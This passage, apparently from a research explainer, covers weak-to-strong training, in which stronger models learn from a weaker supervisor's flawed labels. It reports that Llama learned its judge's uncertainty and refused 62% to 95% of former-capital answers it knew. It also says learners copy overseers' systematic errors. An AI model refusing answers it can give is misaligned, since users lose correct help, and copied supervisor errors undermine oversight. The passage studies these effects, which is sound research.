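
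Several results support the first view. In their experiments, larger learners copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to copy them. They also trained linear classifiers on correct labels to read the answers from the learner's internal activations. The classifiers were right 72% of the time before the learner trained on weak labels and 78% afterwards, so training on the flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read. Ding and Zhang's finding that learners improved about as much from misdirected token scores also suggests that the learners already had some of the ability.

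Yue and Vance provide more direct evidence. When they blocked the words "I don't know", Llama named 94% of the former capitals it had been refusing to name. They also trained models without a judge or answer key, rewarding each model for giving the answer that was most common among its own samples from before training. On new questions, these models scored within 0.2 points (on a scale of 0 to 100) of models trained with the answer key.

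But Llama still learned the judge's uncertainty and exaggerated it, even though it had the correct answer. It refused 62% to 95% of the former capitals that its own judge would have accepted. Burns and colleagues also found signs of copying. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, though they could identify that moment only with correct labels. The learners had started to fit the teacher's errors before they had seen all the data once. With unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should produce a perfect copy of the teacher.

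Part of the gain may come from the learner adding some of the teacher's knowledge to its own, rather than from elicitation or copying. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) proposes this to explain how a learner that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by training on a teacher that is right 70% of the time. The explanation relies on the two models having different knowledge, so a learner would gain less from a supervisor that resembles it.

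A learner seems more likely to pick up its supervisor's mistakes when they follow a pattern it can easily recognise. Burns and colleagues' initial tests with artificial errors suggest that learners improve more on their teachers when the errors are harder to imitate. Yue and Vance's results fit this, since a learner can apply a simple rule like "reject capitals of former states" to other answers but can't do the same with a wrong verdict on a single answer. Human supervisors' mistakes may often follow similar rules, such as preferring confident answers, and a model trained on human writing is likely to recognise them.
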